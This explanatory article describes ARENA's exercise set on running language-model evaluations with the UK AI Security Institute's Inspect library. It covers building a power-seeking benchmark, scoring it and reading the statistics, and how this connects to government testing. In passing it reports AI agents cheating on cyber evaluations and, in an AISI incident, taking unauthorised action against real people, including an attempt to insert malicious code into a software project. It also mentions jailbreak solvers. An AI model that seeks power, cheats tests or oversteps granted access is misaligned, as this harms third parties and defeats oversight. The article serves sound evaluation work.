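# ARENA 3.3: Teaching Language-Model Evaluation with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Library

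## What is ARENA's exercise set on Inspect, and when was it added?

"Running Evals with Inspect" is a set of programming exercises in the curriculum of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a London bootcamp that trains engineers for technical work on AI safety. It is numbered 3.3 because it is the third set in chapter 3, which covers the evaluation of language models. Learners start the set with a list of test questions already prepared. They use Inspect, a free software library from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI systems, to put the questions to a model and score its answers. ARENA first taught its evaluations week, which included Inspect, on 16–22 September 2024.

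### The bootcamp

ARENA lasts four to five weeks, depending on whether participants take the optional opening week on the basics of neural networks. It takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office in Shoreditch that also houses AI safety organisations and other training programmes. One of the later weeks covers transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Another covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and another covers evaluations. Participants spend the last week on a project. On most days they do some short reading and then work through structured exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants in the room.

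ARENA's course is hard to get into. ARENA 8.0, held in May and June 2026, received 571 applications, and 26 people finished it. For the ninth iteration, ARENA asked for applicants who code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. But anyone can read the exercises online for free, and ARENA runs a Slack group for people who study them independently, so some people work through 3.3 without coming to London or having a teaching assistant to ask.

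ARENA numbers its bootcamps like software releases, so ARENA 4.0 was the fourth. Exercise set 3.3 takes its number from its chapter and is unrelated to ARENA 3.0, which ran in early 2024 and had no evaluations week.

### Evaluations, AISI and Inspect

An evaluation, or "eval", is a repeatable test of a model, with fixed inputs, a fixed way of running the model on them and a rule for scoring its answers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supported ARENA 4.0, uses the word to mean the whole measurement process, from the test conditions to how the tester reports the results. By this definition, a list of questions is only part of an evaluation. The same model can get a different score on the same questions if the instructions or the scoring rule change.

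arena-in-12-weeks' *Designing language model evaluations*, part of an anonymous self-study companion to the ARENA exercises, distinguishes capability evaluations from alignment evaluations. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as help someone plan a cyberattack, and alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as flatter users who are wrong. ARENA's week includes both, in multiple-choice form and with agents, which are models that use tools in a loop over many steps.

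Some plans for governing AI depend on evaluation results. Under an "if-then" commitment, for instance, a developer promises to take a protective step if a model reaches a set level of ability. Open Philanthropy points out that these commitments rely on accurate evaluations. If the test is faulty, a model could pass that level without anyone taking the step.

The British government built its own team for this work. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled that the responsible department had one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than thirty technical researchers. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, so documents from 2024 use that name.

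AISI released Inspect on 10 May 2024 under an open-source licence, free for anyone to use and adapt. In *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the UK government described it as a software library for testing specific abilities of a model, such as knowledge, reasoning or autonomous action, and scoring the results. The government had in mind users such as start-ups, universities, AI developers and other governments. Hogarth hoped that AI safety institutes, research organisations and academia could build on Inspect, and asked people outside the institute to try it and send feedback. The library has grown considerably since then, and the AI Security Institute's current guide points to ready-made versions of more than 200 benchmarks (standard sets of test items) and describes support for several kinds of agent.

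### How the evaluations week came about

In its July 2024 call for applicants, ARENA announced that its fourth iteration would add a week on evaluations. Participants would build their own multiple-choice benchmark and test current models on it, then learn to build and evaluate agents. None of the three earlier iterations had included such a week, but the programme's structure would otherwise stay broadly the same. The second iteration had lasted six weeks and covered neural networks, transformers and interpretability, among other subjects.

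ARENA did not name Inspect in that call. The library was about two months old when applications opened on 6 July. The evaluations week began on 16 September, and ARENA lists Inspect among its topics in the impact report on the iteration, so the course adopted the library within about four months of its release. It is unknown whether the team had already chosen Inspect in July.

In that report, ARENA said it added the week because evaluations had become a crucial field of AI safety and because, "to our knowledge", there was no high-quality teaching material on safety evaluations. The team offered no survey of what other courses taught, so the second reason is best read as the impression of people who had looked for such material.

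In the comments under ARENA's July call, someone answering for the team wrote that the field was growing fast and urgently needed progress, and that jobs were multiplying both in technical safety testing at AI labs and in governance. The commenter said this would make evaluation skills valuable to people who wanted to contribute soon. There were many methods to learn, but also "a lot of minefields for producing false or misleading results", which the team thought was an especially important reason for a good curriculum to exist.

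Of these arguments, the one about misleading results seems the strongest, because it would hold even if the job market cooled. A badly designed evaluation can finish without the crashes or visible misbehaviour that often reveal a bug in a program, and nobody can tell from its plausible-looking score that half the questions were ambiguous. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper on the upkeep of a public collection of evaluations written for Inspect, supports the point in a different way. It concludes that evaluation needs specialised infrastructure, statistical rigour and community coordination beyond what ordinary software development requires. If that is right, even the experienced software engineers ARENA often admits have something to learn about evaluation.

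These arguments don't explain why ARENA chose Inspect, since they would apply just as well to a course built on another framework. ARENA gave no reason in either the July call or the 4.0 report. Plausible motives are that the library was free, AISI was asking for outside users, and ARENA wanted to prepare people for jobs in safety testing, but this is a guess.

The team that produced the week was also new. ARENA credits Chloe Li, who also led the programme, and James Hindmarch with designing the curriculum for the fourth iteration. This credit covers the whole curriculum and does not identify who wrote the Inspect exercises. Gracie Green ran operations and James Fox was director.

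The bootcamp grew at the same time, from 11 participants to 33, chosen from about 350 applicants. The new material therefore had a fairly large first audience.

### The place of 3.3 in the chapter

The chapter follows the order in which a tester would work. Set 3.1 introduces evaluations and threat models. A threat model is a realistic scenario in which an AI system's ability or tendency leads to harm, and testers use it to decide what to measure. The organisers of a free public workshop in San Francisco, advertised on Meetup, used 3.1 to introduce the whole subject. They based their live coding on it and added discussion of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and of why evaluations are hard to do well.

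In set 3.2, participants build the dataset by writing a program that uses a language model to generate the test questions, which is much faster than writing hundreds by hand. Sets 3.1 and 3.2 make up one week of arena-in-12-weeks, which spreads a selection of ARENA's exercises over twelve weeks. That week is meant to produce an evaluation plan and a dataset.

In 3.3, learners run the evaluation. After that, they build an agent and "scaffold" it, which means giving the model the tools and instructions it needs for a longer task. ARENA described the same sequence to applicants in 2025, this time naming Inspect. Participants would build a multiple-choice benchmark, use Inspect to evaluate current models on it, and then move on to agents.

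The parts depend on each other. Suppose a tester worries that a model tells people what they want to hear about their health. The tester first works out how this could hurt someone and what the model would have to do, such as reassure a user who describes alarming symptoms. The tester then writes questions, each with a reassuring option and an honest one, for Inspect to run. If the honest option is always the longest, a model could score well by picking long answers, and running the test carefully would not fix that. A learner who starts at 3.3 with somebody else's questions can get the software working, but skips the decisions that determine what the score measures.

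### Changes since 2024

ARENA has taught the evaluations week in every iteration since the fourth, and Inspect has stayed on the list of topics throughout.

| Iteration | Evaluations week | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | 16–22 September 2024 | First evaluations week, before reinforcement learning |
| ARENA 5.0 | 19–23 May 2025 | Week moved to after reinforcement learning |
| ARENA 6.0 | 22–26 September 2025 | Topic list mentions agents within Inspect |
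| ARENA 7.0 | 26–30 January 2026 | No new topic on the list |
| ARENA 8.0 | 15–19 June 2026 | New material on AI control |

Evaluations had been chapter 3, after reinforcement learning, since the July 2024 call, but the first cohort studied evaluations before reinforcement learning. The 2025 swap made the timetable match the chapter numbers. ARENA saw no substantial difference afterwards in how participants engaged with either subject, as one would expect if neither week depends much on the other.

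Changes to the content are harder to trace. After the first run, the team wanted less time spent on prompting models by hand and more on building evaluation infrastructure and testing agents. A year later, ARENA's report on the sixth iteration listed "implementing LLM agents within Inspect" as a topic, where the two earlier reports had only "implementing LLM agents". This fits the plan and suggests that by autumn 2025 participants used the library for agents as well as for multiple-choice questions. The evidence is thin, however, because the lists for ARENA 7.0 and 8.0 omit "within Inspect", and the difference may only be in phrasing.

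The clearest addition is AI control, the study of how to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. In the call for its seventh iteration, ARENA offered control as an option for participants who wanted to go beyond evaluations. But in its report after that iteration, ARENA did not list control among the topics, and it promised new control material for the eighth. Hindmarch wrote that material, and ARENA taught it in June 2026. For the ninth iteration, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026, ARENA planned an introduction to control and a set of evaluation case studies, alongside the benchmark that participants build and run through Inspect.

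### The exercise page and its date

The exercises have also moved to a new address. ARENA used to host its chapters on separate pages made with Streamlit, a tool for turning Python code into web pages. In its report on the seventh iteration, written between February and May 2026, ARENA announced learn.arena.education, a single site for all its material. The Streamlit pages remain online so that existing links keep working, but ARENA no longer updates them. Because AISI continues to develop Inspect, the code on the old 3.3 page may stop matching the library.

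ARENA first taught the evaluations week in September 2024, but the date it put the 3.3 page online is unknown. ARENA developed the evaluations content for its fourth iteration and included Inspect in it, so some form of the Inspect material must have existed by 22 September 2024. The page may have gone up before, during or after the course, and its present title and number could be later still. The current text may also differ from what the first cohort worked through, since ARENA planned to restructure the week's material, clarify key concepts and add harder exercises as soon as that first run was over.

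## How does a learner turn a set of questions into an Inspect evaluation?

Learners reach 3.3 already knowing which answer to each of their questions would worry them. They then write a Python program, which can fit on one screen, with a dataset, a solver that gets an answer from the model, a scorer that judges the answer, and a Task that joins these three. Interpreting the percentage the program produces takes longer than writing it.

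### What the file of questions contains

Readers of arena-in-12-weeks, an outsider's version of the exercises, finish 3.2 with about 300 questions on one tendency, power-seeking by default. Each question describes a job and two plans that would do it equally well, but one takes more data, money or authority than the job needs. The `answer_matching_behavior` field gives that plan's letter. ARENA's own files may differ in detail.

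Every later score depends on that letter being right. In a small recorded trial, arena-in-12-weeks had a model draft six questions and then grade them. The model gave all six 10 out of 10, but two had the letter on the wrong plan. Six questions are far too few to estimate an error rate, but a hypothetical example shows how such mistakes would affect the score on a full set. Suppose a model picks the greedier plan 20% of the time and one label in ten is wrong. The correctly labelled questions contribute 18 percentage points to the score. The mislabelled ones count as matches whenever the model picks the modest plan, which adds another 8 points, so the learner would see a score of 26% instead of 20%.

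The companion also has learners check that the more power-seeking plan is evenly distributed across the answer letters. If it were option B in 200 of the 300 questions, a model that always answered B would score 67% even if it had no tendency to seek power.

### From a record to a Sample

Suppose an assistant has to draw up next week's rota for a hospital ward (this example is not from ARENA's exercise). Option A is to use the staff list the manager supplied. Option B is to ask first for permanent editing rights over the personnel system. Both options produce the same rota on time, so B is the power-seeking answer.

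Inspect stores each question as a `Sample`, which has its own field names, so the learner writes a small function that copies each record into those fields. The question becomes the `input`, the two plans become the `choices`, and the letter of the power-seeking plan becomes the `target`. The choices go in without their letters, because Inspect adds the letters when it shows the question to the model. Anything else worth keeping, such as the type of power-seeking, goes into `metadata`.

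The whole program, without its import lines, could look like this:

```python
def record_to_sample(record):
    return Sample(
        id=record["id"],
        input=record["question"],
        choices=[record["answers"]["A"], record["answers"]["B"]],
        target=record["answer_matching_behavior"],
        metadata={"system": record["system"],
                  "category": record["behavior_category"]},
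    )

@task
def power_seeking():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("questions.json",
                             sample_fields=record_to_sample,
                             shuffle_choices=42),
        setup=system_message("{system}"),
        solver=multiple_choice(),
        scorer=choice(),
    )
```

The `shuffle_choices` setting puts each question's options in a random order and changes the target letter to match. In the rota question, the editing-rights option might move from B to A, and the target would then become A. Shuffling matters because a model may favour a letter or a position whatever the options are. If the power-seeking plan always came second, it would be impossible to tell whether a model chose it for its content or its position.

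Shuffling spreads that bias over both kinds of answer but does not remove it from any single question. Asking every question in both orders would address this, but it takes twice as many calls. In a pilot of eight calls, arena-in-12-weeks did this, and the model chose the same plan whichever letter it was given.

The number 42 is a seed, which makes the random order repeatable. A learner comparing two runs should use the same seed for both, so that the order of the options doesn't change along with what they are testing.

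### How solvers work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* defines a solver as a Python function that receives a `TaskState` and returns it, usually after changing it. The task state holds the conversation so far for one sample, as a list of messages, along with the model's latest output and the original question with its options and metadata. Inspect also gives the solver a function called `generate`, which sends the conversation to the model, adds the reply to the list and stores it as the output.

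Every solver takes in and hands back the same kind of object, so a learner can chain several together. These are the built-in ones most relevant to a question set:

| Solver | What it does to the task state | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| `system_message()` | Adds standing instructions to the conversation | 0 |
| `chain_of_thought()` | Rewrites the question to ask for reasoning before the answer | 0 |
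| `generate()` | Sends the conversation to the model and stores the reply | 1 |
| `self_critique()` | Obtains a critique of the reply, then asks for a better answer | 2 |
| `multiple_choice()` | Adds the lettered options to the question and calls `generate` | 1 |

In the rota example, the task state's conversation starts with only the question. `system_message()` adds the assistant's instructions before it. `multiple_choice()` then rewrites the question to include the two options and calls the model. Suppose the model replies "B". After the shuffle, B is the manager's staff list, so the model has turned down the extra power. The task state now contains the whole exchange and is ready for scoring. The program has no separate `generate()` step because `multiple_choice()` already calls the model.

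Self-critique needs more care in a test like this. The default prompt defines a good answer as one that never refuses, which is an odd standard for a safety test, where refusing may be reasonable. The prompt also includes the original question but not the options, which Inspect stores separately, so the critic would be judging an answer such as "B" without the text of that option. A learner who wants a critique step would do better to write a solver that includes the options in the critique prompt, and then check in the log that the score reflects the revised answer.

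Learners who look for examples online will also find code that gives Task a `plan` instead of a `solver`. "Plan" was Inspect's early name for the chain of solvers, and the code in an early version of the UK AI Security Institute's *Workflow* uses it throughout. According to the institute's *Changelog*, version 0.3.31, released on 24 September 2024, deprecated `Plan` in favour of `Solver` and introduced `chain()` for joining several solvers into one. ARENA's first evaluations week had ended two days earlier, so its participants very probably wrote `plan`. Inspect's log files still use `plan` as the name of the field that lists the solvers.

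### Changing only the solver

Keeping the solver separate from the questions and the scoring rule makes controlled comparisons easy. Suppose the learner wants to know whether the model seeks power more often when it reasons before answering. They can run the same Task twice and replace only the solver:

```python
eval(power_seeking(), model=model_name)
eval(power_seeking(), model=model_name,
     solver=multiple_choice(cot=True))
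```

Setting `cot=True` prompts the model to write out its reasoning before the final answer, which is called chain of thought. The dataset, scorer and model stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the new solver or chance.

However, the replacement removes the task's whole default solver. If the system message had been part of that solver, the second run would have lacked it, and the two runs would have differed in two ways instead of one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* recommends a `setup` step for anything that must remain when the solver is replaced, so the example puts the system message there.

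The wording of the questions can also spoil the comparison. The sample questions in arena-in-12-weeks include a system instruction to reply with only A or B. A model that is also asked to reason first gets conflicting instructions, and the learner can't know which one it will follow. The learner should remove the system instruction before either run, so that only `multiple_choice()` specifies the answer format.

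ARENA's first cohort could not have used the chain-of-thought option for multiple-choice questions, because Inspect added it on 30 September 2024, eight days after their evaluations week finished.

### Scoring the answers and reading the log

For multiple-choice questions, the scorer is `choice()`, which compares the model's letter with the target. The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* describes scorers for other kinds of answer. `match()` looks for the target at a set place in the reply, by default the end, and `includes()` looks for it anywhere. `model_graded_qa()` uses a model to grade open-ended answers, and this is the model being tested unless the learner specifies another.

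In the rota example, the target is the power-seeking option, so Inspect marks a power-seeking answer as correct and the staff-list answer as incorrect. The figure that Inspect labels "accuracy" is therefore the rate of power-seeking, and a high accuracy is undesirable.

This reversal also affects replies that contain no usable letter. Since August 2024, Inspect has scored a multiple-choice reply as incorrect if it cannot find an answer in it. That seems fair on an ordinary knowledge test, because a model that fails to answer has not shown that it knows the answer. Here it would count a garbled reply, or a refusal to choose, as a choice against power. If 30 of 300 replies were unusable and 60 showed power-seeking, the logged rate would be 20%, but the rate among usable replies would be 22%. The gap could also differ between runs, since asking for long reasoning may change how often the model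 ends with a clear letter.

A learner can catch this by reading the log. Before paying to run all 300 questions, they would normally try a few with a command such as `inspect eval power.py --limit 10`, plus the model's name. Inspect writes a log for every run, with its settings, overall results and the full conversation for each sample. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* advises checking the log's status first, because a run that stopped halfway still produces a log.

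The command `inspect view` then opens the logs in a browser, where the learner can see each sample's messages, the answer the scorer extracted, and the score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* suggests filtering for incorrect answers to separate real mistakes from scorer failures, such as an answer in an unexpected format. In a power-seeking test, that filter shows the answers that seem well-behaved, which people have less reason to question. If the answer column is empty for any of these samples, the scorer extracted no answer but the sample still counted as well-behaved, so the measured rate of power-seeking is too low.

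By default, Inspect stops the run at the first technical error rather than treating it as a bad answer. If the learner tells it to continue, it leaves samples with scoring errors out of the calculation, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* explains. The percentages from two runs can then be based on slightly different sets of questions.

### What a score of 20% means

Suppose the log for the full illustrative set is clean, and the model chose the power-seeking option in 60 of 300 questions, a rate of 20%. Another 300 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate, and the standard error estimates how much the rate would typically vary. For a rate p measured on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.2 × 0.8/300), or about 2.3 percentage points. Inspect reports it next to the accuracy, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Best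 Practices for Evaluations* treats those two numbers as the minimum for any test with yes-or-no outcomes.

A 95% confidence interval turns this into a range of plausible rates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no scores, which here gives about 16% to 25%. The choice of method matters most when the behaviour is rare. If the model had never chosen the power-seeking option in the 300 questions, the simple formula would give a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that the true rate was certain to be zero. The Wilson interval would still allow a rate of up to about 1.3%, which could matter for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

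The interval only covers uncertainty from the choice of questions and doesn't measure whether the model understood them. A model might pick the staff list because it has no tendency to seek editing rights, or because it failed to recognize that editing rights would give it more control. So arena-in-12-weeks pairs the tendency test with a capability check on the same options, in which the model must identify the plan that gives it more access. In Inspect, this needs only another Task with a different question and the same target.

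If the model identified the power-seeking plan in 294 of 300 cases, the 20% would look like a real preference. If it identified the plan in only 160, close to the 150 expected from guessing, the 20% would be very weak evidence about its attitude to power. The capability check should run separately, since asking a model to identify the power-seeking plan before asking what it would do reveals what is being tested.

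The companion's pilot included another control, in which the job required the larger allocation. The model chose it every time, so it was not just picking whichever option sounded modest. The score still measures only choices in short written scenarios, and a model with real access to a hospital's personnel system might behave differently.

### Comparing two runs

Now suppose the chain-of-thought run gives 75 power-seeking answers out of 300, or 25%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the two runs were independent, for example because each used its own random set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.3² + 2.5²), or about 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the 5-point rise would then run from −1.7 to 11.7 points. That interval includes zero, so it would be unclear whether reasoning made the model choose power-seeking answers more often.

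But both runs used the same 300 questions. Some scenarios probably elicit the tested behavior in both runs and others in neither, and chain of thought doesn't cause that variation between questions. A paired comparison removes it by looking at how the answer to each question changed. The 2024 article *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends this kind of question-level analysis for comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to one model with two solvers.

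For each question, the change is +1 if the model switched to the power-seeking option, −1 if it switched away, and 0 if it gave the same answer. An average change of 5 points means that 15 more questions switched towards power than away from it, regardless of the total number of switches. The standard error does depend on that total. It is √((s − d²)/n), where s is the share of questions that switched, d is the average change, and n is the number of questions.

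| How the answers changed | Switched to power-seeking | Switched away | Standard error | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly stable | 20 | 5 | 1.6 points | 1.8 to 8.2 points |
| Unrelated between runs | 60 | 45 | 3.4 points | −1.7 to 11.7 points |

Both rows have the same overall scores, 20% and 25%. When answers are mostly stable, the results are good evidence of a real rise. If each of those 25 switches had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 5 would occur only about 0.4% of the time. When answers are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the standard error, which is again 3.4 points. The learner can't tell from the two percentages which row applies and has to check the logs.

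Inspect can export its logs as tables with one row per sample, so a learner can match the runs with a few lines of code. Matching requires a reliable identifier for each question, which is why the example program includes an `id`. Inspect can number the samples itself, but if the learner shuffles the questions, the same number may refer to different questions in the two runs.

Pairing doesn't correct for near-duplicate questions, which are common when a model writes 300 of them. Suppose the set contains 60 scenarios worded five ways each, and the model answers all five the same way. The learner then has only 60 independent observations, and the standard error of the original 20% is about 5.2 points instead of 2.3. Inspect can correct for this with a clustered standard error, which treats related questions as a group, but only if the learner has recorded each question's scenario in the metadata.

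The model's randomness is another source of noise, since the same question can get a different answer each time it is asked. Inspect can ask each question several times, in repeats called epochs, and average the results before it calculates the score. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) list deciding how much to resample among the problems they had to work on. Running five epochs would turn 300 model calls into 1,500. This would give a steadier result for each question, but it would not make up for a narrow set of scenarios.

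## How does the course connect to government evaluation practice?

ARENA teaches participants to use Inspect, the software that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test AI models, and some AISI staff have spoken at the bootcamp. From late 2024 until some time in 2026, newcomers could also submit evaluations to a public collection that AISI helped found. These links look informal, and there is no public evidence that AISI commissioned, funded or certified the exercises.

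### What AISI tests

AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by the institute's director, Beaumont (2025). The government uses the findings in its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries, according to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

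Some of this testing resembles exercise set 3.3. In September 2024, the month of ARENA's first evaluations week, AISI published lessons from months of asking models hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI has since built private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry.

In other tests, agents try to break into simulated computer networks, and specialists try to get past a model's safeguards. AISI also runs studies with human participants. In one, people without scientific training wrote laboratory protocols, some with a model's help and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with the model. Inspect can run a question set or an agent task, but a study like that also needs volunteers and a comparison group.

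### Why the institute wrote its own framework

JJ Allaire, who founded the software company RStudio (now Posit), developed Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI. In a 2025 talk, he said that AISI used Inspect for nearly all its automated evaluations. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) annotates the talk slide by slide. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, which develops Inspect with AISI.

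Allaire gave reproducibility as the main motive for Inspect. Researchers have usually published each benchmark with its own code, so a team that wants to run ten benchmarks has to learn ten programs, and small differences in setup can change the scores. Inspect runs almost any benchmark with a single command and logs the settings needed to repeat the run. Reproducibility probably matters more to a government than to most users, because a company told that its model is dangerous will want to know how the testers reached that result.

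That doesn't explain why AISI couldn't adapt an existing framework. The institute was more specific about why it later added tools for confining agents during tests. It had found the available products too limited. Some could run an agent's Python code securely, for example, but prevented the agent from using the internet or the file system. AISI may have had similar trouble with evaluation frameworks in 2023, but this is a guess.

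The reasons for releasing Inspect for free are better documented. In the AI Security Institute's progress report of May 2024, Ian Hogarth argued that AI requires coordination across borders and institutions, and that open-source software can help. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* quotes him as saying that successful collaboration on safety testing needs "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations".

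AISI also benefits, because outsiders improve a tool that its own testers depend on. Inspect had more than 50 contributors in November 2024 and more than 240 by June 2026. AISI listed some of the organisations that had adopted it that month. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, switched from its own framework to Inspect after a three-month trial. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, built a platform for large evaluations on top of Inspect and contributes code to the library.

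### What a learner's evaluation shares with AISI's

A learner who finishes 3.3 has written an evaluation in the form that AISI's testers use. Someone at the institute could run the learner's power-seeking test on another model without rewriting it, and the log would have the same layout as the institute's own logs.

Allaire's talk described `sheppard`, AISI's internal package of jailbreaking techniques, in which each technique is a solver. A tester imports one and places it before the step that calls the model. Running the same questions with and without that solver shows how much the jailbreak weakens the model's safeguards. A learner who has compared a plain run with a chain-of-thought run has already done the same kind of experiment.

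Reading logs is also useful in both the course and government evaluation. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A tester who looks only at the score could mistake cheating for real skill.

The format is also used outside government, and Husain lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Inspect's users. Someone who learns Inspect is learning a common tool of the field, which they could use at AISI or elsewhere.

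### Speakers from AISI and Arcadia Impact

ARENA has brought in guest speakers from AISI and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that worked with AISI on the public collection of evaluations. Two AISI staff, Joseph Bloom and Shannon Yang, gave careers talks at ARENA's fifth iteration in 2025. The table shows the speakers from the two organisations at the next three iterations.

| Iteration | Speakers in evaluations week | Other talks by AISI staff |
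|---|---|---|
| ARENA 6.0 | Cozmin Ududec (AISI), Justin Olive (Arcadia Impact) | Joseph Bloom and Shannon Yang, on careers |
| ARENA 7.0 | James Mann (Arcadia Impact) | Shannon Yang, on careers |
| ARENA 8.0 | Justin Olive (Arcadia Impact) | Jordan Taylor, in interpretability week |

Ududec, Bloom and Taylor are all named at the front of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so participants probably heard from people close to the government's research. But Ududec was the only AISI speaker in these three evaluations weeks. ARENA hosted that talk in September 2025, a year after it first taught the material, so the talk is poor evidence that AISI shaped the exercises.

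The link to Arcadia Impact has been steadier. Olive co-wrote the 2025 paper on maintaining the public collection with two others. ARENA and its next iteration each had someone from Arcadia Impact in evaluations week, alongside Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. Participants therefore met regular users of Inspect even in the weeks when nobody from the institute spoke.

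### Inspect Evals, the public collection

AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, created the collection, called Inspect Evals. AISI announced it on 13 November 2024, about two months after ARENA's first evaluations week. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been building their own private versions of the same benchmarks. This duplicated work, and nobody outside each organisation checked its code. The collection started with dozens of evaluations and an open invitation to add more.

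This was an obvious next project for someone who had just finished 3.3. Many contributors rewrote a published benchmark for Inspect, so they needed the skills from the exercises but didn't have to invent a test. Abbas and colleagues organised some of them into five-week cohorts, in which one project manager oversaw five to ten engineers. Before coding, each volunteer wrote a plan covering the method, the scoring and how to verify the result, and the project manager and another volunteer reviewed it.

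AISI paid for the development and maintenance of the collection. Open Philanthropy, which had also supported ARENA 4.0, supported the cohorts. The nearest thing to a financial link between the institute and the course is through a shared donor and a separate project.

#### Lessons from maintaining it

Checking that a rewritten benchmark still measures the same thing was hard. The maintainers wanted results within 5% of the original, but they often found larger gaps, because papers tend to leave out settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Contributors who couldn't afford to run the whole dataset ran a random sample, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the questions.

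These two rules conflict. Suppose a model scored 60% on a benchmark of 500 questions, and a volunteer tests a perfect copy on 50 of them. The standard error is about 7 percentage points. If the rule means 5 percentage points, the perfect copy would fail the check nearly half the time by chance, and a faulty copy could easily pass. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

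They also have a method for deciding how many times to repeat each question. They run 100 random questions ten times each, then measure the variance between answers to the same question and the variance in average scores between questions. Repeating a question K times divides the first variance by K. Once the result is much smaller than the second variance, more repeats add little.

The power-seeking test, with its 300 questions and a score of 20%, shows why. If the variance is 0.06 between repeats and 0.10 between questions, the standard error with one run is √((0.10 + 0.06)/300), or 2.3 points. Six runs reduce it to 1.9 points but require 1,800 model calls instead of 300. More repeats could never bring it below 1.8 points, so a learner with money left over would do better to write more questions.

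For tests of agents, the maintainers relied more on reading logs. Contributors had to check them by hand to rule out failures caused by the test itself, such as a broken tool that makes an agent score zero regardless of the model's ability. These checks matter more when code is shared, because everyone who uses a faulty evaluation from the collection gets the same wrong result.

#### A newcomer's contribution

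One contributor who was new to evaluations rewrote a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, and the maintainers accepted the new version. In MACHIAVELLI, a model plays text adventure games in which it can reach its goals by fair means or by lying, stealing and killing, and the benchmark counts how often it behaves unethically. Nothing indicates that the contributor had attended ARENA, but 3.3 prepares people for this kind of work.

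The contributor found a rule in the original program that the published paper did not seem to mention. If a model failed to give a valid choice number, the program picked an option at random. Some of those picks would be unethical, so a model could get a worse ethics score just for ignoring the answer format. This mattered in practice because Claude Haiku, one of the models tested, almost always started to reason aloud when told to give only a number. Unusable replies cause the same kind of trouble in the power-seeking test.

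Money was also a limit here. The contributor ran each of the 30 games once per model, except with Claude Opus, for which the credits ran out after 24 games.

#### Who can contribute now

In June 2026 AISI's *Inspect Evals*, the collection's website, still directed contributors to a guide for submitting new evaluations. The collection is now a project of Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks. According to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026), the project description in the 23 November release, the maintainers now accept code only from contributors they have approved in advance. They give no reason in the description.

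Anyone else can report a fault, with logs that demonstrate it, or list a new evaluation in a public register that links to code the author keeps elsewhere. Someone who finishes 3.3 today can still make an evaluation easy to find this way. But unless Generality Labs approves them first, they can't add it to the collection itself, and they may miss the detailed review that made the cohorts useful for learning.

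### What government testing needs besides Inspect

In June 2026, AISI released the Engineering Playbook, a guide to its methods that divides its evaluation infrastructure into five layers. Inspect belongs to the first layer, and exercise set 3.3 teaches part of that layer. The other four isolate the tests, manage access to model providers, give researchers a place to work, and supply enough computing power for the largest open models.

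A multiple-choice test needs little isolation because the model can only return text. An agent can write and run code, so testers confine it to a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sets out three separate decisions for the tester: which tools to give the agent, how strongly to protect the host computer and how much of the network to open. Learners who move on to agents face the same isolation problem on a small scale. Inspect has a "local" option that runs an agent's commands in the same file system as the evaluation, and Allaire warned people to use it only if the evaluation is already inside another sandbox.

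AISI's own precautions fell short in July 2026. It was running a cyber evaluation with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters, to see the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer rejected. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The agents used internet access that the testers had given them and did not break out of the sandbox.

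The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most testing. It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessed how it designed them. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, supported the work.

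One cause of the incident was that, in some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to the agent without breaking the rules. A similar mistake in a classroom question set would produce a misleading score, but in a live cyber test it can affect people outside the test. AISI therefore now checks that each task can be solved in the way its designers intended.

Government tests also draw on expertise that a one-week course can't supply. AISI gave its biology and chemistry questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Readers need those figures to judge whether a model's score of 50% is alarming or poor. A model grades the laboratory protocols, and AISI had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check that the grades were valid. ARENA's participants generate their questions with a language model and have a few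 days to turn them into a test.

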